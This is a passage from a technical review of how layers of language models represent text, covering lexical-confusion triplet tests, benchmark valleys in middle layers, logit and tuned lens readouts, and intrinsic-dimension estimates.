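The contrastive loss that D K and colleagues measured rises around layer 15, either because the embeddings there rank texts less well or because their similarities merely lie closer together. A test that uses only the order of the similarities can distinguish these cases. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) ran such a test at every layer of six models, and added benchmark tasks and a probe for individual words. On most of these measures, layers at about 40–60% of model depth did worse than the layers before and after them.

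Four of the models are the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (12 billion). The other two, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B, were trained further to embed texts. KaLM's developers started from Gemma 3 and replaced its causal attention with full attention, which lets every token receive information from the whole text.

### Same words, different meaning

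Each item in the test is a triplet: a text (the anchor), a paraphrase of it, and a distractor that shares most of its words but means something else. One triplet looks like this:

- anchor: "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building."
- paraphrase: "The building contains the parked motorcycle."
- distractor: "A motorcycle is parked outside of a building."

A layer passes if it places the anchor and the paraphrase closer together than either of them is to the distractor. The success rate of layer $\ell$ is the share of triplets it passes:

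$$SR_\ell = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(a,p,d)\in\mathcal{D}} \mathbb{I}\Big[d_\ell(a,p) < \min\{d_\ell(a,d),\, d_\ell(p,d)\}\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of triplets, $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $d_\ell$ is the distance between two embeddings rescaled to length 1, which equals $\sqrt{2-2s}$ when their cosine similarity is $s$. If the anchor has a similarity of 0.90 to the paraphrase and 0.95 to the distractor, the distances are 0.45 and 0.32, so the layer fails this triplet. A layer that arranged the three texts at random would pass a third of the time, and a lower success rate means that shared words outweigh shared meaning.

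The size of the gaps between similarities does not affect this score. The constant vector that raised the contrastive loss in an earlier example would not change the success rate.

Causal attention makes the motorcycle triplet harder. The anchor and the distractor both begin "A motorcycle is parked", so those four words have identical hidden states in both texts at every layer. The paraphrase begins differently and shares none of these states. Averaging over all tokens therefore pulls the anchor towards the distractor, even at the last layer.

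Rizwan and colleagues took 4,752 triplets of image captions like the one above from SugarCrepe++. The distractor in each replaces or swaps an object or an attribute, or replaces a relation. They built another 125,000 triplets from CounterFact, a collection of unfinished statements of fact. In one example, the anchor is "Justin Fleming was originally from", the paraphrase is "Justin Fleming was native to", and the distractor is "Andrew Durante is originally from". They sampled 5,000 statements, kept the distractors with the most similar wording, and formed 25 triplets from each statement.

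In the four models without embedding training, averaging the tokens generally worked better than taking the last one. The difference was clear on CounterFact and usually small on SugarCrepe++. The examples suggest that this depends on how the sentences end. In the CounterFact triplet, the anchor and the distractor both end in "from" while the paraphrase ends in "to", so the last token makes the anchor look closer to the distractor until later layers replace information about the word with information about its context. All three motorcycle sentences end in a full stop, so their last token doesn't create this bias.

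With averaged embeddings, the success rate often dipped in the middle layers, then recovered and levelled off. With last-token embeddings, it mostly stalled or rose slowly over the same range. Both separated paraphrases from distractors more reliably only in the later layers, and even there failures on SugarCrepe++ remained common. The success rate ignores the size of the gaps, so the dip means that at least some middle layers order texts less accurately.

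D K and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, so their curves could not show whether the weak region depends on instruction tuning. The comparison with base models indicates that training on next-token prediction is enough to produce it. The two versions have similar success rates up to about the middle of the network, after which the instruction-tuned models improve faster. Instruction tuning therefore mainly changes the success rates after the weak region.

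Rewording the instruction placed before each text barely affected the averaged curve for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3. The curves for different instructions had an average distance correlation of 0.993. For the last token, the correlation was 0.78, and most of the variation was in the second half of the network.

The two embedding models passed nearly every CounterFact triplet, in which the distractor names a different person or place. On SugarCrepe++ they did best when the distractor changed the main object and much worse when it changed only a colour, a size or a spatial relation. Embedding training reduces the influence of shared words but does not remove it.

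Choosing a late layer doesn't seem to remove the problem either. Rizwan and colleagues tested BERTScore, a common measure of summary quality, which compares hidden states from layer 40 of an encoder. They took 500 news summaries and had a language model write a text for each article that reused the article's words but was about something else. BERTScore rated this text at least as highly as the real summary in 64% of cases.

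### Recovering the input token

A layer might confuse texts that share words because its hidden states still mostly encode those words. To check, Rizwan and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to identify the token that had been the input at that position. The probe first applies a trained affine map to the hidden state $h$, then compares the result with the embedding $e_v$ of every token $v$ in the vocabulary:

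$$z = W_\ell h + b_\ell, \qquad \text{score}(v) = \cos(z, e_v)$$

A softmax turns the scores, multiplied by a trained constant, into probabilities. Training starts with $W_\ell$ as the identity matrix and lightly penalises departures from it. Before the first layer, where the hidden state is the token's embedding, the probe would be right without any training.

In the earliest layers, the probe identifies the current token easily. Its loss then rises to a peak near the middle of the network, falls as the token becomes partly recoverable again, and rises again near the final layers. One would expect this last rise if the final layers replace information about the current token with a prediction of the next one.

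The peak in the middle is more surprising, because these are also the layers where shared words cause the most errors in the triplet test. The two results are compatible because the probe predicts the exact token from its hidden state, while the triplet test compares whole texts. Two texts with the same words in the same order can have similar hidden states throughout, even when it is hard to identify the words from those states. The middle layers lack a representation of meaning strong enough to outweigh that similarity.

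Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 language models for a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked", which is close to token identity. They found a simpler curve than the 2026 study did. On English, the probe's accuracy starts at 80–100% and declines with depth, and they report no late recovery. Besides having a different target, their probe learns its own weights for every word instead of using the model's embeddings.

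Their dictionary-form probe was only slightly more accurate than a control probe that had to learn a random label for each word, so memorisation may explain much of its success. Their probe for grammatical endings, such as plural or past tense, beat its control by 40 to 60 percentage points and stayed near 90–100% accurate at every depth in English. Some linear probes therefore still work in the middle of the network.

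### The valley in benchmark scores

Rizwan and colleagues then scored each layer on tasks from MTEB, using the unweighted average of the token vectors for the four ordinary models and the last token's vector for the two embedding models. On classification, retrieval, sentence similarity and text-pair matching, scores improved through the early layers, fell at about 40–60% of the depth, and recovered near the top. The best layer was usually among the last few, but not always the last one.

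Higher scores are better here, so a valley in them corresponds to a hump in the contrastive loss. The valley and the hump occur at similar relative depths. D K and colleagues found their hump near layer 15, which is at 47% of the depth in a 32-layer model and 54% in the 28-layer Qwen2-7B. The two studies used different models, texts and averages, so the agreement is good evidence that the weak region is not an artifact of one particular loss or temperature.

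Reranking and clustering tasks showed no valley. Reranking scores stayed almost constant with depth, and clustering scores rose unevenly. The clustering score depends on an algorithm that assigns each text to exactly one group, so a small change in the embeddings can move many texts to different groups at once. Rizwan and colleagues suggest that the data and this method of scoring explain the difference, but they leave the question for later work. The flat reranking curve is harder to dismiss, because reranking compares similarities much as retrieval does.

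In another test, which didn't use pooling, they trained a probe on each layer of the two ordinary Gemma 3 models to identify which sense of a word a sentence uses, such as a river bank or a savings bank. Accuracy again fell in the middle layers and partly recovered, although the later layers never beat the early ones. Because the probe uses a single word's hidden state, a long BOS vector in an average can't produce this dip. BOS may still add to the hump in D K and colleagues' curve, but it is unlikely to be the whole cause.

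### Does low entropy mark the best layers or the worst?

Skean and colleagues credited compression, meaning low prompt entropy, with making the middle layers good at embedding. Rizwan and colleagues measured the same quantity and concluded nearly the opposite. Entropy again fell towards the middle of the network and rose towards the output, but task scores dipped where entropy was lowest and starting to rise, and the best scores came in later layers. They describe the model at the dip as "maximally compressed but not maximally meaningful" and suggest that the re-expansion makes the embeddings sensitive to meaning.

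Their results contradict the simple rule that the most compressed layer is best. The evidence that re-expansion improves embeddings is as weak as the earlier evidence for compression, because both rest on two curves that change at similar depths. Rizwan and colleagues acknowledge that their probes don't establish a causal mechanism.

The low-entropy region is also too wide to single out the valley. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues place it at roughly 20–85% of the depth, which covers the valley and many of the better-scoring layers on both sides. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) used two related measures of how many directions the hidden states occupy. In Qwen models, both measures start high, fall to a minimum in the middle and rise again. In two Llama models and Mistral-7B, they are already near their minimum in the first layers. If low entropy alone made embeddings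 poor, those models' early layers should also score poorly, and scores should not rise and then fall.

Other measurements support the earlier conclusion that prompt entropy carries little information about the content tokens. Skean and colleagues found only mild compression in the separate outputs of attention and the feed-forward networks. The sharp drop in entropy appeared once the model added these outputs to the residual stream. A vector with a large norm that stays in the stream across layers would produce this pattern.

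Li and Subramani measured how many directions the hidden states of ordinary words occupy across many sentences. In Llama, Gemma and OLMo-2 models, the number declined gradually, with no bottleneck in the middle layers. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, it collapsed in the middle layers and recovered only in the last ones, and the collapse coincided with extremely large values in a few coordinates. These values could be massive activations again, this time on words that begin a sentence. Rizwan and colleagues found their valley in newer Llama and Gemma models, so it may occur without any sharp compression of the words themselves.

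KaLM is the best test of the link with entropy. Full attention left its entropy roughly constant with depth, yet Rizwan and colleagues report a similar valley. So, at least in this model, the middle layers can be weak without an entropy dip. But KaLM was initialized with weights from Gemma 3, which does have the dip, and later training may have removed the dip while leaving its effects on the middle layers. Testing a model trained with full attention from the start would give clearer evidence.

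Entropy is also a poor way to choose a layer. *Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing a layer without labelled data across 383 combinations of encoder, task and readout. Choosing by entropy scored 0.29 percentage points lower than always taking the last layer. Choosing by effective rank, which favours vectors that spread over many directions, scored 0.45 points higher than the last layer, and the best possible choice would have scored 3.00 points higher. Entropy varies less in these encoders than in decoders, but the small gain came from favouring spread, which is the opposite of what the compression account would predict.

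### Can a middle valley and a middle peak both be right?

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that average scores on 32 MTEB tasks peak at 25–75% of the depth. That range is wide enough to contain two peaks with a weaker region between them. Mistral-7B's contrastive loss, for example, has low points at 25% and 69% of the depth and rises between them.

| Study | Score | Best regions | Weak region between them |
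|---|---|---|---|
| D K and colleagues | contrastive loss | 16–36% and 69–89% | around 47–54% |
| Rizwan and colleagues | MTEB, by type of task | the last few layers, with a lower peak before the valley | 40–60% |
| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | MTEB, average of 32 tasks | 25–75% | none reported |

The width of the "25–75%" range resolves only part of the conflict. However the range is read, the best layers in the last row beat the late ones by 10–20%, whereas Rizwan and colleagues found that the last few layers are usually the best.

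The choice of tasks could account for some of the difference. Of the 32 tasks, ten are clustering or reranking, the two types without a valley. If the other 22 dipped by 6 points and these ten stayed level, the average would still dip by about 4. Mixing the tasks therefore makes a valley shallower but doesn't remove it, unless the dips fall at different layers in different tasks. The 32 tasks also include no retrieval. Ten of the 32, including Banking77 and the STS Benchmark, appear in both studies, so curves for the shared tasks alone would be a fair comparison. The published curves don't show this because they average over larger groups.

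Model size is a less likely explanation. Rizwan and colleagues found the valley in both Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 12B. Gemma 3 12B is larger than the decoders Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran the 32 embedding tasks on, but Llama 3.2 3B falls well within their range of 410 million to about 8 billion parameters. The two studies had no models in common, however, so differences in training data or design between older and newer families could still matter.

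The pooling method can change which layer performs best. Batra and colleagues tested 25 mostly small models and found that the best layer was in the first third of the network in 61.1% of runs that averaged the tokens. When they instead used the CLS token, a special token that many encoders use to summarise a text, the best layer was in the last third in 66.8% of runs. When Lin and colleagues gave ordinary decoders a summarising prompt, the last token performed best at or near the second-to-last layer.

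The pooling method doesn't explain Rizwan and colleagues' late peak, because their best layers still came late when they averaged the tokens of their ordinary models. But pooling may change how much performance drops in the middle layers, and they give benchmark curves for only one kind of pooling per model. Running the same models on the shared tasks with both kinds would show how much of the disagreement comes from pooling, from the tasks, and from the models.

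### How embedding training reshapes the curve

In the two embedding models, the benchmark scores form more of a plateau than a valley. They stay roughly constant or rise slowly through the middle layers, then climb sharply and peak in the last few layers. Rizwan and colleagues also call this a valley, which makes the shape sound more uniform across models than it is.

A sharp late climb makes sense because the contrastive loss acts directly only on the final layer's embedding. The last few layers also did best in models trained only to predict text, so a late peak isn't specific to embedding training. The embedding models differ more clearly in their flatter middle and steeper climb.

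Some of that flattening may come from the readout, because the embedding models' benchmark scores use the last token and the ordinary models' scores use an average over tokens. In the triplet test, even ordinary models tended to stall rather than dip in the middle layers when the last token was used instead of an average. Comparing KaLM with the original Gemma 3 doesn't isolate the effect of embedding training either, because KaLM's developers also changed the attention.

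Batra and colleagues found that the best layer still depends on the pooling method after embedding training. In encoders trained with a contrastive loss, the best layer was near the end when they used the CLS or last token, but early when they averaged the tokens. Anyone who wants to truncate such a model would therefore need to plot the layerwise curve with the pooling method they intend to use.

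The geometry of the layers also suggests a late change in the embeddings. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* tracked the main directions of each layer's embeddings and located the depth where their path through the network bends most sharply. This depth averaged 89% of the way through the network in 12 decoders trained for embedding and 78% in six ordinary language models. The two groups contain different models, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to training. The late bend is consistent with the steep rise in task scores near the final layer, but a sharp bend doesn't by itself mean better embeddings.

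## Next-token loss read out at each layer

Developers train a decoder to predict the next token, so most readers would expect a layerwise loss curve to plot next-token loss. This loss should fall with depth, and in most experiments it does. Researchers disagree about whether it falls evenly across all the layers, mostly in the second half, or only up to a layer some way before the end. To see why they disagree, we have to look at how each group turned a hidden state into a prediction.

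### The logit lens

The simplest readout is the logit lens from *interpreting GPT*, which applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding to an intermediate hidden state. Belrose and colleagues make explicit what this leaves out. If $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$ and $f_j$ is the update computed from $h_j$, the scores that a model with $L$ layers actually produces are

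$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}\Big[h_\ell + \sum_{j=\ell}^{L-1} f_j(h_j)\Big]W_U$$

The logit lens sets the sum to zero. It gives the prediction the model would make if every later layer added nothing.

In GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that the earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense and sometimes shallow guesses, such as a word of the right part of speech. By the middle of the network, the model's eventual answer usually ranked near the top, but not always. One test text contained the phrase "when people say plasma" and later stopped just after a second "when people say". GPT-2 correctly continued with "plasma", but the lens ranked that word low until the last few layers. The model must have carried the word in a form that the unembedding doesn't decode. *PatchLens* (2026) makes the broader point that information the model uses later may never appear as a top-ranked token.

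The method works much worse on some other models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top prediction was often just the input token. The lens also systematically favours some words. When Belrose and colleagues averaged predictions over many positions in GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of a small Pythia model and one about 75 times larger differ by 0.0068 bits.

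### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues changed the logit lens in two ways. The logit lens drops the updates made by layers after $\ell$, which may not average to zero, so they replaced the missing sum with a trained constant vector $b_\ell$. Layers may also use different coordinates for the same feature, so they multiplied the hidden state $h_\ell$ by a trained matrix $A_\ell$. The resulting tuned lens applies the logit lens to $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$.

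The model and its unembedding stay frozen while training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_L \,\|\, q_\ell)\big]$$

Here $p_L$ is the model's final distribution over the next token, $q_\ell$ is the lens's distribution at layer $\ell$, and the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two agree. The lens is trained to match the model's own output rather than the true next token, so training does not push the lens to learn things about language that the model hasn't learned.

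A small example shows what such a map can correct. Suppose a model has two numbers per hidden state, a vocabulary of four cities and no normalisation. The unembedding scores each city by the dot product of the hidden state with the city's vector: Paris (1, 0), Rome (0, 1), Oslo (−1, 0) and Bern (0, −1). Two equally common texts continue with "Paris" and "Rome". An early layer doesn't distinguish between them. A middle layer does, but its hidden states are all rotated by 90 degrees. In the last layer, they are in the right position.

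| Layer | Hidden state before "Paris" | Hidden state before "Rome" | Loss, fixed unembedding | Loss, trained map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 1.39 | 0.71 |
| Middle | (0, 4) | (−4, 0) | 4.04 | 0.04 |
| Last | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | 0.04 | 0.04 |

At the middle layer, the fixed unembedding reads the "Paris" text as Rome and the "Rome" text as Oslo, so its loss is far worse than the 1.39 of an even guess. One matrix corrects both:

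$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A\begin{pmatrix} -4 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

No map can separate the texts at the early layer, and even the best map can only favour the two likely cities over the other two. The trained map shows that the answer is already present at the middle layer and that the last layer only changes its format. The fixed unembedding makes all the progress seem to happen at the last layer.

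The tuned lens gave lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer of the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B. Belrose and colleagues describe perplexity as falling with each successive layer. To check whether the lens relies on the same features as the model, they looked for directions in the hidden state at layer 18 of Pythia-410M that strongly affected the lens's output, then replaced the hidden state's value along each direction with its average. The directions that most affected the lens's output also tended to most affect the model's final output, with a rank correlation of 0.89. This partly addresses the criticism in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that the logit lens is correlational and not causal.

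Predictions read out at successive layers can move steadily towards the model's final output without becoming more accurate. When Belrose and colleagues gave three models prompts whose worked examples had wrong labels, accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last one. An earlier layer can therefore be more accurate than the last one even with a next-token readout, at least when the prompt is misleading.

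### Perplexity and multiple-choice accuracy

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues applied the logit lens to several decoders on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity fell from above 10,000 in the early layers to between 10 and 25 at the last, so next-token loss fell from above 9.2 to between 2.3 and 3.2. Perplexity changed little in the first few layers, and in several models it improved most sharply in roughly the last 15% of the depth.

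D K and colleagues didn't plot next-token loss at each layer, but their explanation of the drop-rise-drop shape depends on it. If the final layers convert a representation into a prediction, next-token loss should fall quickly where the contrastive loss climbs, and it does. However, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe the fall in perplexity as steady, with no hump like the one in the contrastive loss around layer 15. Whatever makes text embeddings worse there doesn't seem to make next-token prediction worse.

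Performance on multiple-choice questions improved at later layers. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested models on answering school science questions (ARC Easy and ARC Challenge), choosing plausible endings (HellaSwag) and working out what a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande). In the larger models, accuracy stayed almost flat through the first 40–60% of the layers and then rose sharply. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised the final scores but didn't change the shape of the curve.

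Perplexity can improve while accuracy stays flat, because accuracy improves only when the right answer ranks first. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found a two-step process that would produce this pattern. They applied the tuned lens to four models answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In roughly the first half of the network, the letters A to D became the top-ranked tokens. In the second half, the top guess switched among them.

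They then tested the two steps without the lens. While Pythia-6.9B was answering an MMLU question, they replaced the hidden state at the answer position with one from the same layer in a sentiment task. The model still answered with a letter when they did this in the early layers, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it after the transition. The early hidden state evidently doesn't determine which answers are possible, since later layers can still get the options from the rest of the prompt.

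### Does every layer contribute equally?

He and Su (2024), in *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, did without the unembedding altogether. At each layer, they fitted a linear regression that predicts the next token's index, meaning its number in the vocabulary list. Their measure is the prediction residual, the share of the variation in the index that the regression fails to explain:

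$$\mathrm{PR}_\ell = \frac{\sum (x - \hat{x}_\ell)^2}{\sum (x - \bar{x})^2}, \qquad \hat{x}_\ell = w_\ell \cdot h_\ell + b_\ell$$

Here $x$ is the index of the true next token and $\bar{x}$ is the average index. A value of 1 means that the hidden state is no help, and 0 means perfect prediction. In 20 open models, including Mamba and RWKV, which don't use standard attention, they found that

$$\mathrm{PR}_\ell \approx \rho^{\,\ell-1}\,\mathrm{PR}_1$$

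for some $\rho$ between 0 and 1. Each layer reduces the residual by about the same factor. He and Su call this the law of equi-learning and conclude that a model has reached half of its predictive capability at its middle layer.

The index is a strange thing to predict, because a regression that gives 5,001 when the answer is 5,000 scores almost perfectly even if the two tokens have nothing in common. Tokenisers that build their vocabulary by merging frequent pairs tend to give common pieces low numbers, so a regression can probably score well by predicting roughly how common the next token is. When He and Su shuffled the numbering, or used a measure that doesn't depend on the index, the residual still fell with depth, but the steps were less clearly equal. They say that the law's dependence on their original measure needs more investigation.

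The fit is also a weaker test than it looks. For GPT-1, $\rho$ is about 0.993, which reduces the residual by only about 7% over 12 layers. Over such a narrow range, shrinking by a constant factor looks the same as shrinking by a constant amount. The correlations between depth and the logarithm of the residual range from −0.983 to −0.997, but for each model He and Su chose whichever of eight text collections gave the strongest correlation. On other collections it was as weak as −0.85. Even a high correlation is compatible with very unequal steps. If progress grew with the square of depth, the last quarter of the layers would contribute seven times as much as the first quarter, and the correlation would still be about 0.97.

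The results show that next-token information generally becomes easier to extract with a linear readout as depth increases. The evidence that the layers contribute equally is much weaker.

### The generalization ridge

Chang, Deng and Chen (2025), in *The Generalization Ridge*, report that information about the next token peaks before the final layers and then declines. They mostly studied models fine-tuned on a single task. In one task, GPT-2 Small received nine numbers from a sequence that rises by a fixed step and wraps around at 13, as hours do at 12. Each number was paired with a random one as noise, and the model had to predict the tenth number in the sequence. The test also included sequences that wrapped around at other values.

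To estimate the information, they took the last token's hidden state for each of $N$ prompts, and the embedding of each correct next token, and scaled all these vectors to length 1. From the hidden states $z_i$ they built a matrix of similarities between prompts:

$$(G_Z)_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2}{2}\right)$$

They built $G_Y$ from the answers in the same way. To each matrix they applied the same entropy formula as for prompt entropy, which gives a value $S(G)$ that is high when the vectors are well spread out. The estimate is

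$$I(Z;Y) \approx S(G_Z) + S(G_Y) - S(G_Z \circ G_Y)$$

where $\circ$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry and rescales the result so that its eigenvalues add up to 1. For GPT-2 Small, Chang and colleagues compared this estimate with the accuracy of predictions taken directly from each layer:

| Layer (of 12) | Estimated information | Accuracy, wrapping at 13 | Accuracy, other values | Overall accuracy |
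|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.188 | 0.2% | 35.4% | 17.8% |
| 10 | 0.272 | 53.4% | 56.9% | 55.2% |
| 11 | 0.248 | 79.2% | 52.7% | 65.9% |
| 12 | 0.019 | 93.2% | 50.0% | 71.6% |

Between layers 11 and 12, the mutual information estimate falls by more than 90% while overall accuracy rises. True mutual information shouldn't fall, because Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the last token's final hidden state almost surely identifies the whole prompt, which means no earlier layer can hold more information about the answer. The drop in the estimate must therefore reflect something other than lost information.

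The distance between hidden states is a likely cause of the sharp drop in the estimate at the last layer. Suppose there are just two prompts, with different answers whose embeddings are at right angles. The hidden state identifies the answer as long as the two hidden states differ at all, so the true mutual information is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The estimate is 0.56 if the hidden states are also at right angles, but only 0.03 if their cosine is 0.99, although a linear classifier could still separate them perfectly. A last layer whose hidden states all point in similar directions would therefore produce a sharp drop without losing any information. Chang and colleagues got the same shape with two other similarity functions, but those also depend on how close the vectors are.

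The accuracy figures support a narrower version of their claim. From layer 10 to layer 12, accuracy on the sequences GPT-2 was fine-tuned for rises by 40 points, while accuracy on the others falls by 7. The last layers seem to specialise in the training task. Chang and colleagues also froze the model and trained only one multiplier per layer to strengthen or weaken that layer's update. The final layers got less weight when the multipliers were trained on sequences with other wrapping values than when they were trained on the original task. Accuracy on the sequences with other wrapping values rose from 39% to 65%, but accuracy on the original task fell from 100% to 72%. Because the multipliers were trained on the new kind of sequence, this is evidence of adaptation more than of generalisation.

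Chang and colleagues also found an early-to-middle peak in two models without fine-tuning, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, on news summarisation. The target was the entire reference summary, so this peak is weak evidence about next-token prediction.

### How much of the disagreement comes from the readout?

The readouts differ in how they respond to changes that leave the information in a hidden state untouched:

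| Readout | Rotating every hidden state | Adding one large vector to every hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | large effect | large effect |
| Tuned lens, retrained | no effect | no effect |
| Regression of He and Su | little or no effect | little or no effect |
| Estimator of Chang and colleagues | no effect | large effect |

The perplexities above 10,000 that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found in early layers are a clear case of a readout problem. Gupta and colleagues found that the ten most common tokens in English Wikipedia make up about a quarter of the text, the next 90 about 18%, the next 900 about 19% and the rest about 38%. A predictor that used only these shares and spread the probability evenly within each group would reach a perplexity of about 3,400 with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, or about 6,200 with 250,000. In early layers, the fixed unembedding does worse than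 this predictor, which ignores the preceding text. Part of the later fall in loss must therefore come from bringing the hidden state into a form that the unembedding can decode.

A trained map removes some of this effect, but how much depends on the model. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the tuned lens gave sensible predictions at depths where the logit lens gave none. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compares the two in a 12-layer model by the share of tokens whose top prediction was right. After the first layer, the share was 3.0% with the logit lens and 9.0% with the tuned lens. After the seventh, it was 10.8% and 19.0%, and at the last layer the two agreed. Some of the progress therefore appears at earlier layers with the trained map. But even with the tuned lens, accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points per layer in the earlier part of the network and 5.3 in the later part, so a change of coordinates doesn't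 account for the faster rise in later layers.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues repeated the multiple-choice test with the tuned lens's trained map on Pythia-410M, Pythia-6.9B and LLaMA3-8B, and the accuracy curves barely changed. Linear probes trained on the answers to the same questions did best in the middle layers, so information useful for answering is accessible there. The tuned lens may miss this information because it is trained to predict ordinary text, in which very few tokens are answers to exam questions. The flat first half of the curves therefore shows that next-token predictions from these layers don't yet favour the right answer, but the layers may still hold information about it.

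Trained maps can also mislead, because a map trained to match the model's output will favour common words whenever the hidden state contains little information, whether or not the model itself uses such a guess. Gupta and colleagues found that the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, compared with about a third of its final predictions. Between 60% and 80% of early top predictions later changed. They describe the model as guessing from word frequencies and then refining its guesses. They checked the lens and concluded that the pattern reflects the information available in early layers, but this could be true whether the guesses come from the model or only from the map.

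An average over all tokens also hides large differences between them. In the same study, function words and punctuation appeared in early layers, nouns and verbs appeared later, and the first token of a multi-token fact needed more layers than the rest. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that in GPT-OSS-120B, a large reasoning model, words such as "and" and "is" settled at shallow layers, while answers and the results of sums settled much later. For eight model variants, they measured the share of tokens whose prediction got close to the final one only in about the last 15% of layers. Responses with a larger share were usually more accurate, with an average correlation of 0.69, though each correlation used only five groups of responses. Since they used the fixed unembedding, some predictions that seem to settle late may have formed earlier and only reached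 the output format late.

### Losing the current token while predicting the next

In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) gave an early information-theoretic account of why a representation might get worse as the prediction improves. A decoder's hidden state starts as the current token and has to end as a prediction of the next one. They proposed that each layer discards some information about the input as it builds that prediction.

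One study trained the same six-layer architecture on the same data for three tasks: predicting the next token, filling in masked tokens, and translating. It collected hidden states for 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens and sorted each layer's states into 10,000 clusters. The mutual information between the cluster number and a token measures how much information the cluster gives about that token.

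In the next-token model, information about the current token fell with depth and information about the next token rose. In the masked model, information about the current token fell and then recovered in the top two layers, which fits a task whose output is the token at the same position. In the translation model, information about the current token fell much less. Because only the task differed, these results are cleaner evidence that the training objective shapes the curve than Skean and colleagues' comparison of image models. But they concern information about single tokens, so they don't show which layers would make the best text embeddings.

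Clustering is a coarse readout, and Voita and colleagues acknowledge that mutual information is hard to estimate from high-dimensional samples. They therefore also mixed the hidden states of a word such as "is" with those of similar words such as "are" and "was", and counted how often a state's nearest neighbours came from the same word. The curves from this second test looked much like those from clustering.

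Later work confirms the overall trade-off in larger models. He and Su repeated their regression with other targets in GPT-2 XL, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, RWKV-Raven-14B and Mamba-2.8B. As depth increased, hidden states became worse at predicting the current and previous tokens and better at predicting the next two. The index is still a strange target for regression, but the result agrees with the clusters and the nearest neighbours.

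The decline isn't always steady. Rizwan and colleagues found that the current token is hardest to identify near the middle of the network, then becomes partly recoverable before fading again. The timing also depends on the model and the readout. With the logit lens, the input token disappears from GPT-2's top predictions after the first layer, but in BLOOM and OPT-125M it often remains the top prediction for more than half the network.

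The current token becomes harder to read but is not lost, according to the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues. In GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that the input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands out of 50,257 well after the first layer, and that the rare word "plasma" was strikingly well preserved. *interpreting GPT* suggests that early layers may keep unusual words accessible so that later positions can copy them.

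## Intrinsic dimension and brain recordings

Next-token loss generally falls all the way to the last layer, so it doesn't explain why middle layers do well on other tasks. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, looked for a geometric explanation. They found a stretch of layers, usually in the first two thirds of the network, where the hidden states of different texts vary in more independent ways than in the surrounding layers. Later studies found that roughly the same layers best predict the brain activity of people listening to stories.

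### Estimating dimension from neighbouring points

The intrinsic dimension of a set of vectors is the number of coordinates needed to locally describe the surface they lie on. A crumpled sheet of paper takes up three dimensions, but two coordinates still locate any point on it.

Cheng and colleagues estimated this number from the distances between neighbours. If points lie evenly on a surface of dimension $d$, the number of points within a distance $r$ of any one of them grows in proportion to $r^d$. Let $r_k$ be the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour. Reaching the $2k$-th neighbour takes in twice as many points, so

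$$\left(\frac{r_{2k}}{r_k}\right)^d \approx 2, \qquad d \approx \frac{\log 2}{\log (r_{2k}/r_k)}$$

On a line, a point's 64th nearest neighbour is about twice as far away as its 32nd. On a flat sheet it is about 1.41 times as far, and in 20 dimensions only about 1.035 times. GRIDE, the estimator they used, finds the dimension that makes the ratios observed at all the points most likely. Noise distorts the estimate if $k$ is too small, and the curvature of the surface distorts it if $k$ is too large, so they chose a $k$ at which the estimate was stable, typically around 32.

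They studied five decoders: OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B. Each has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state. They drew 50,000 passages of 20 words from each of three corpora: novels, Wikipedia articles and a mixed collection called the Pile. They kept only the last token's hidden state, because it is the only one computed from the whole passage.

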